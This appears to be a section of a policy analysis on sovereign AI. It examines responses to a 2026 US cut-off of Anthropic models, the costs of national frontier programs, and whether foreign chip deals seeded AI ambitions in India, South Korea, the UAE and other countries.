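The first reactions were about access. On June 17, at the G7 summit in Evian, President Emmanuel Macron led talks on how Europeans could use the best American models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) described growing European distrust of American dominance in AI and said Macron had raised the question of access forcefully. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also seemed to support fairer access, according to Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026).

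At the end of the summit, Macron announced that a group of democracies would build a platform for common standards and security cooperation, with ministers due to meet in September (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). He announced no funding for it. The same summit produced 195 critical minerals projects worth €64 billion, so these governments could announce joint investments when they had prepared them.

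The shutdown set off a debate in India about AI independence. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year, and calls to adopt open-source models instead. The fund was proposed within two days of the shutdown, so it shows how people reacted but not whether the government will pay for it.

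| Country | Step | Kind of commitment | Link to the June shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Fund of $5 billion a year | Proposal | Direct |
| France and partners | Platform for cooperation among democracies | Statement | Direct |
| Britain | £1.1 billion hardware plan, published in June | Spending plan | Probably small, since preparation takes longer than weeks |
| South Korea | Frontier program of 4.7 trillion won | Budget passed in December | Possible, but the plan grew out of an earlier contest |
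| Qatar | Agreement in November for up to 300,000 American chips | Purchase | Opposite to what the cut-off view predicts |

South Korea's program is the best candidate for a frontier effort that the cut-off helped create. The timing fits, but its vice science minister described a new phase of competition that began with Anthropic's preview of Mythos in April, two months before the shutdown. A more capable American model would have given South Korea a reason to try harder even if Koreans had never lost access to it. The shutdown didn't start the project, though it may have made the budget easier to defend.

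Qatar's agreement is some evidence against the view that cutting off supply leads countries to seek their own frontier AI. Five months after Washington showed it could switch off a model overnight, Qatar chose to rely more on American technology. One reason may be that chips a country has already received are harder to take back than access to a model.

In the CNAS index, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent, and about half of the projects added since January disclosed none. This may mean countries are turning away from foreign suppliers. If they are doing so because they fear a cut-off, that fear came before the shutdown, because the data end in June 2026, less than three weeks after it, and a government needs longer than that to set up a project. CNAS does give fear of a cut-off as the reason more countries are training models from scratch.

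Some customers looked for another supplier instead. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argued that Europeans and Asians were turning to less erratic sources of AI, including cheap Chinese open-weight models. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* made a similar prediction. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which gave these customers a much better fallback. But K3 was far behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws, the ability that had led Washington to restrict Fable. In a test by British and American government researchers, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on about twenty.

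Chinese models can become unavailable too. China could keep its companies' next models closed, and according to reports in July, the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A government that has already downloaded the weights and owns enough chips to run them can keep using those models in either case.

### What independence would cost

Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated that a serious response to the shutdown would cost about $500 billion over four years. He assumed that no single middle power could afford a frontier program, so he designed one for a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia, which others could join later.

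| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centers for them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other ways to keep political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computers and existing supercomputers, until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
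| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centers could be off by a lot, though he trusts the order of magnitude. They are far higher than the cost of a single training run. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for training a 2026 frontier model and one to three billion for one in late 2027. But a developer also has to pay for thousands of experiments, for the AI agents that do much of its programming, and for the next model. South Korea plans to spend $3.5 billion, less than a hundredth of Leicht's total, so either it has found a much cheaper method or its program will not keep up with the leaders for long.

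Even with enough money, such a coalition would depend on the United States, because it would still buy its chips from Nvidia and would at first need American AI agents to write its code. The American government, whose unreliability had inspired the project, could therefore stop it. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten in return to withhold European chipmaking machines and other parts of the supply chain, but admits that this would be very risky. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees.

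He predicts that none of this will happen, and offers the plan partly to show how far governments are from paying for what they say they want. He is just as skeptical of the cheaper option, a national developer that stays some months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington cuts off access to the best models, the second best will not protect a country from those who have the best, and that if Washington keeps them available, the country is better off buying them.

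Woodward and Rogoyski disagree about the value of second best. Much defensive cybersecurity work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need a frontier model, and a given level of ability gets cheaper quickly. They say that the computation needed to reach it halves about every eight months through better algorithms alone. Their advice to governments is to combine several modest measures:

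- data centers under national control that can run open-weight models for government and critical services, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars;
- versions of open-weight models adapted to national languages, for a few million dollars each;
- experts who can test and operate models, for tens of millions a year;
- agreements with the United States on notice, consultation and exemptions for allies before any future restriction.

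They also want users of important systems to have two independent suppliers and a locally stored open-weight model, and to practice switching between them. A country that did this would still have AI after another shutdown like the one in June, though the AI would be worse for a while.

Leicht's argument is more convincing if frontier models soon determine who wins wars or how whole industries fare. The modest measures are clearly enough for a three-week interruption in which older models kept working. Governments seem to agree so far, since most of what they have funded is closer to Woodward and Rogoyski's list than to Leicht's. If that continues, they will respond to cut-offs by building many backup systems and starting very few frontier programs.

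### Help first, then a cut-off

The cut-off view and the seeding claim can both be true, because only a country that relies on a service is hurt by losing it. Losing American uranium hurt Argentina because it had research reactors to fuel, and Brazil because it had planned power stations around American supplies. A country with no reactors lost nothing when the rules changed in 1978. Assistance may therefore create the need for supplies and some of the skill to produce them, and a cut-off may then give the country a motive to produce its own.

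If assistance led to weapons programs only when it was interrupted, countries that received it would still start more programs than countries that didn't, and a researcher who didn't record the interruptions would attribute the extra programs to the assistance itself. Part of Fuhrmann's correlation could have arisen this way. To find out, someone would have to add each broken contract and refused license to the data, and with so few program starts the answer might still be unclear.

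In AI, customers who reach a model over the internet are hurt most by a cut-off but are often the least able to train a replacement. Countries that own chips and employ experienced developers lose less and can respond. A second shutdown would probably send most of the first group to another supplier. A frontier program would be more likely to start in a country such as France or South Korea, where companies already train models and could remind ministers of their earlier warnings.

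## Which came first, the assistance or the ambition

A government that wants to train frontier models needs many advanced chips, and most countries have to buy them abroad. Ambitious countries would therefore receive more AI assistance than others even if assistance had no effect on ambition. This reverse causation is the third alternative explanation to the seeding claim, and it is also a problem for the nuclear statistics.

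### Ten invented countries

In a hypothetical group of ten countries, four already want a frontier program. Three buy large clusters of foreign chips. The fourth tries to, but the deal falls through and it rents computers abroad instead. Of the six with no such ambition, one buys a large cluster for its banks and hospitals. Five years later, the first four have all started frontier programs and the other six have not.

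| | Countries | Started a frontier program |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a large cluster | 4 | 3 |
| Did not buy one | 6 | 1 |

Three-quarters of the buyers started a program, but only a sixth of the other countries did. The clusters made no difference, because the ambitious country without one started a program anyway and the unambitious country that bought one did not. But a researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that buying a cluster makes a program four and a half times as likely.

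A researcher would avoid this mistake by comparing ambitious countries only with each other, and the remaining countries only with each other. That requires knowing which countries were ambitious before they received assistance, and a government may want its own models for years before it says so.

A formal model of government spending helps to show where the two views differ. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, describe a government that divides its budget among data, compute, models and local norms. Its control over its own models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

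M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC

Here x is the money the government spends on models, and a is how well it turns that money into results. D and C are its capacity in data and compute, and θ is how much these two reinforce each other. The government also gives each goal a weight. If it puts more weight on models, it will spend more on them. At a given cost of public money, it will also spend more on compute, because compute raises M. So wanting models leads the government to buy chips, as in the invented example.

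To represent the seeding claim, the planning model would have to let a purchase change the weight on models or the skill, a, in later years. Singh and Sengupta keep both fixed, which is reasonable for planning, but it means their model can't settle which view is right.

One way to test the two views is by the order of events. If a country committed to building its own models before any large foreign deal, the deal can't have started the ambition. The opposite order proves much less, because a government that already wants its own model may well buy the chips before saying so.

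### India

India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, and the order of its earliest events favors the seeding claim. On September 8, 2023, Nvidia announced that it would work with the conglomerate Reliance Industries on data centers and on "India's own" large language model (NVIDIA, 2023). Prime Minister Narendra Modi had met Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, according to Business Today's *Reliance and Nvidia partner to develop AI apps for India* (2023). The Indian government did not formally commit to such models until six months after the announcement.

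Its interest in AI hardware is older than that, however. The electronics ministry, MeitY, had set up seven working groups to plan a national AI program, including one on compute and another on Indian AI chips. The groups deliberated for months before the government received their report in October 2023, according to Singal (2023), *First Edition of IndiaAI report submitted to Centre*. None of the groups listed in the report, which IndiaAI published, focused mainly on foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt).

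India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a program of about $1.2 billion, on March 7, 2024. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists "indigenous" foundation models alongside 10,000 or more AI chips, and gives India's "tech sovereignty" as one of the aims. In the government's own program, the ambition to build models and the plan to buy chips therefore date from the same decision.

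The idea of an Indian model was already public before September, which weakens any argument that Nvidia and Reliance seeded it among officials between then and March. In June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in Delhi that it was hopeless to compete with his company in training such models, and the head of Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT company, publicly accepted the challenge. Tech Mahindra's laboratory later became one of the Mission's model developers. The success of ChatGPT would probably have led India to consider its own model even without Nvidia's offer.

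| Date | Commitment to Indian models | Foreign deal or purchase |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Nvidia and Reliance plan data centers and an Indian language model |
| March 2024 | Cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission | Same decision provides for at least 10,000 chips |
| During 2024 | Launch of BharatGen, a government-funded model project | |
| January 2025 | Government calls for proposals for foundation models | Microsoft pledges $3 billion; local companies offer more than 18,000 foreign-designed chips |
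| April 2025 | Government selects the startup Sarvam AI | |
| May 2025 | Government selects three more startups | Mission's total passes 34,000 chips |
| October 2025 | | Google pledges $15 billion |
| December 2025 | | Microsoft pledges $17.5 billion |
| February 2026 | Sarvam, BharatGen and others present models at the Delhi summit | OpenAI and Anthropic announce Indian partnerships |
| November 2026 | Launch of Chariot-1, another from-scratch model | |

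The events of January 2025 show how hard it can be to identify a cause from dates. On January 30, MeitY asked developers to propose Indian foundation models, in the press release *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 ten days earlier, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Several Indian AI leaders said that DeepSeek had inspired them. In the same month, Microsoft made its first pledge, MeitY opened the bids for the Mission's chips, and Washington put India in the group of countries facing chip quotas. The call for proposals could have been a response to foreign help, to the threat of losing it, or to a rival's success. But the cabinet had approved Indian models ten months earlier, so these can explain only the timing or scale.

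The large American data-center investments came later still. Six months after Sarvam was selected, Google pledged $15 billion over five years, according to DW, and Microsoft (2025) announced its $17.5 billion investment two months after that. At the summit in February 2026, OpenAI signed a partnership with the Tata Group and Anthropic announced one with Infosys, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. Reuters reports larger plans from two Indian conglomerates, with Reliance investing about $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. These commitments came too late to have started the government's program, but they may affect what India attempts next.

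### What India's program pays for

Private companies install most of the Mission's chips and rent them out at prices set by competitive bidding, and the Indian government pays part of the bill through the Mission. By February 2026 there were more than 38,000 chips, available for 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, according to PIB, the government's press office. The first bidders offered chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon, so even the models that India trains from scratch depend on American designs.

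Most users can have up to 40 percent of their compute costs covered. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that developers of foundation models pay nothing. In return, the state receives a small share of the company. Its share of Sarvam will be 1 to 2 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That is worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's valuation at the time of $1.5 billion, less than a hundredth of what South Korea plans to put into its frontier program.

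Sarvam's models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* says the company trained on more than 4,096 H100 chips, with Nvidia's networking and software, after its earlier clusters proved unreliable in month-long training runs. Nvidia is advertising its own products here, but the account is plausible. It suggests that foreign help improved an existing program, which would matter to a supplier worried about rivals even if the help did not start the program.

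India is still only exploring frontier AI. At the speed per chip that SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, 4,096 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 chips could do it in about eleven weeks if they were all that fast and worked as one machine. But some are slower types, they belong to 14 companies, and Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* places them in six cities. By July 2026 the Mission had divided its computing time among 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

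The Indian government's stated aim has become more modest as foreign supply has grown. In January 2025, a Press Trust of India story carried in Rediff's *India's AI Ambitions* described the planned model as one that could take on ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1. In November 2026, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that India was focused on becoming the world's capital of AI applications, according to Webindia123's *India focused on becoming AI application capital of the world* (2026). The seeding claim predicts the opposite. But politicians' slogans are weak evidence, and Vaishnaw also said that a plan for an Indian AI chip was nearly ready, as Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports.

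India is still interested in training models. The Mission was backing 12 teams in February 2026, and by July the government had identified 20 model proposals for support. Most of the effort goes into problems that foreign developers have neglected. For example, the developers of Chariot-1 created a shared alphabet of 350 letters for 12 Indian scripts. It lets a model process Indian text with as little as 40% of the tokens that OpenAI's method needs, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Using fewer tokens saves money on every query in Hindi or Tamil, even if the model is far from the frontier.

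Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the companies that own the Mission's chips will probably sell computing time to foreign businesses. As in South Korea, owning chips has not led these companies to advocate building a frontier model.

### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

| Country | Early commitment to its own models | First very large foreign chip or data-center deal | Which came first |
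|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | May 2021 (Naver's model); June 2025 (government contest) | October 2025 (Nvidia) | Models |
| United Arab Emirates | September 2023 (largest Falcon model) | May 2025 (Abu Dhabi campus) | Models |
| India | March 2024 (cabinet decision) | September 2023 (Nvidia and Reliance) | Deal, by six months |

In two of the three countries, local developers were training large models well before the biggest deals, so those deals did not create the ambition. This result depends on leaving out smaller deals, because both countries had foreign help when they began. Naver had bought Nvidia chips for its 2021 model, and Abu Dhabi's institute had rented Amazon's cloud for Falcon.

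If any foreign chip counts as assistance, almost no national model is evidence that the ambition came first, because nearly all of them run on American hardware. Japan is a partial exception. Researchers there trained Fugaku-LLM from scratch on a supercomputer with processors from Japan's Fujitsu, as Chavez (2024) describes in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*. They wanted a model that did not rely on foreign technology. A country can therefore want independence without having imported AI chips, although Japan has since installed many of them.

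The Emirates also show that permission and chips don't quickly lead to a frontier program. According to Chavez, the US administration signaled support for frontier-scale training in the Gulf in May 2025. More than a year later, no Emirati model was at the frontier, but most of the promised chips had yet to arrive, so the next few years will be a better test.

### Countries that host compute and stop there

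The seeding claim would be weaker if many countries had plenty of foreign compute but no interest in frontier models. Ireland, Norway and Malaysia are the obvious candidates. Data centers, mostly American, used more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In July 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a site near Narvik, in northern Norway, that they hoped would hold 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. American and Chinese companies have made Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, one of the largest data-center clusters in Southeast Asia.

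None of the three appears to have a frontier program. The only new Malaysian project CNAS mentioned in August 2026 is a regional one in Sarawak.

Norway seems mainly to lack the desire to build its own frontier AI. Its government has a savings fund worth about $2 trillion, so it could afford a serious attempt, and it shares a border with Russia, so it faces a security threat. Few people there have trained large models, but the same was true of the Emirates in 2019, and Abu Dhabi hired people who had. Ireland has healthy public finances and many software engineers, but it faces less of a military threat than Norway, and its politicians worry more about whether the electricity grid can supply the data centers it already has.

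Malaysia comes closest to what we would expect if foreign assistance led countries to seek frontier AI. The Malaysian company YTL announced a partnership with Nvidia in December 2023, and in August 2025 it released ILMU, a language model for Malay. The assistance came first, and the same company later built a model, but a model for the national language is much less ambitious than a frontier program.

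These three countries are weaker evidence against the claim than they look, because they mostly host machines that foreigners own and run. Local engineers learn little from these data centers about training AI models, and much of Ireland's capacity runs ordinary websites and business software. Countries that control their own chips would provide a fairer test.

Denmark has hardware similar to what SK Telecom used to train A.X K1 in South Korea, but no known model on that scale. Its Gefion supercomputer, which a Danish foundation and the government paid for, began work in October 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips. SK Telecom used almost exactly the same number of chips, only slightly newer, in the later stage of training K1. South Korea trained K1 because its government and companies wanted such a model, while Danish researchers had other uses for Gefion, such as drug discovery.

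Singapore has even moved in the other direction, from training its own models to adapting foreign ones. In 2023 its government funded SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia, citing a strategic need for "sovereign capabilities". The developers trained the first version, with up to 7 billion parameters, from scratch, but they adapted Meta's Llama 3 for the second and Google's Gemma 2 for the third. Singapore made this change even though it had the money, access to chips and a team that had trained a model, which together satisfy the second and third premises. The first models used only about a fiftieth of K1's training compute, so Singapore gave up a small effort and not a frontier program. But free foreign models evidently met its needs better than training another from scratch.

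### Why one project follows another

CNAS found that roughly 70 percent of the 41 projects added in the first half of 2026 came from countries already in its index. Every country that had a project in 2023 has since added more. This looks like the process the seeding claim describes, in which a first project trains people and creates supporters who then ask for a second.

Countries that already had a project produced new ones at nearly six times the rate of countries that had none. About 29 of the new projects came from the 57 countries already in the index, or one project for every two countries. The other dozen came from ten of the roughly 135 countries that had had no project, or about one for every eleven.

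But the same gap would appear if first projects had no effect at all. Some governments have more money, more engineers and a stronger wish for independence, so they will start projects more often than others and tend to start their first one early. By 2026 most of them would already be in the index, and most new projects would come from them. The 16 governments with projects in 2023 were overwhelmingly from richer countries. Economists call an effect of the first project on the second "state dependence" and a lasting difference between countries "heterogeneity", and we can't distinguish the two from a single percentage.

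Four-fifths of the new projects were infrastructure, which leaves only about eight for models and data together, or a few more because some count in two categories. Most repeat projects therefore can't be steps from buying compute to training models. The additions that CNAS describes in India were four infrastructure programs, and India had already been funding its own models for more than a year. If the 70 percent figure does reflect an effect of earlier projects, it is mostly that compute projects lead to more compute projects.

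### Comparing deals that arrived with deals that didn't

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a history of each country, including countries that never entered the index. Each history should record when officials first proposed a national model, using budget requests or tender documents if possible, because public announcements come late. It should also date the signing of the deal, the export license and the switching on of the chips separately, since the chips may arrive years after the deal. The researcher could then check whether spending on models built from scratch rises after the chips arrive, and whether it rises more than in similar countries that received none.

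Even similar countries may differ in how much they want their own model, so the best comparison is between countries that bought a cluster and countries that tried to buy one and failed. Of the ten invented countries, the most informative was the ambitious one whose deal fell through, because it started a program without the cluster.

The reason a deal failed matters. If a supplier refuses because it suspects a country of wanting frontier AI, the countries without chips will be the more ambitious ones, and assistance will look safer than it is. A refusal can also create ambition, because the buyer learns that foreign supply is unreliable. Disruptions unrelated to the buyer's ambition make a cleaner test. The Iranian attacks that disrupted plans for the Abu Dhabi campus are one example, though a war can change a government's priorities in other ways. A factory shortage that delayed some orders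 by a year but not others would be a better test.

Export rules offer a less clean comparison. The new American license requirement for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries is meant to prevent smuggling, not to limit their plans for AI. If it causes long delays, a researcher could compare these countries with neighbors such as Vietnam and the Philippines. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister also announced a national AI system with 3,000 chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

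A study of this kind would have trouble finding enough countries. Suppose one country in ten starts a frontier program without assistance and two in ten do with it. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 200 countries in each group, which is more than exist in total. Spending on training models from scratch would be a more practical outcome to measure, because it varies from year to year in dozens of countries, including many that will never attempt a frontier program.
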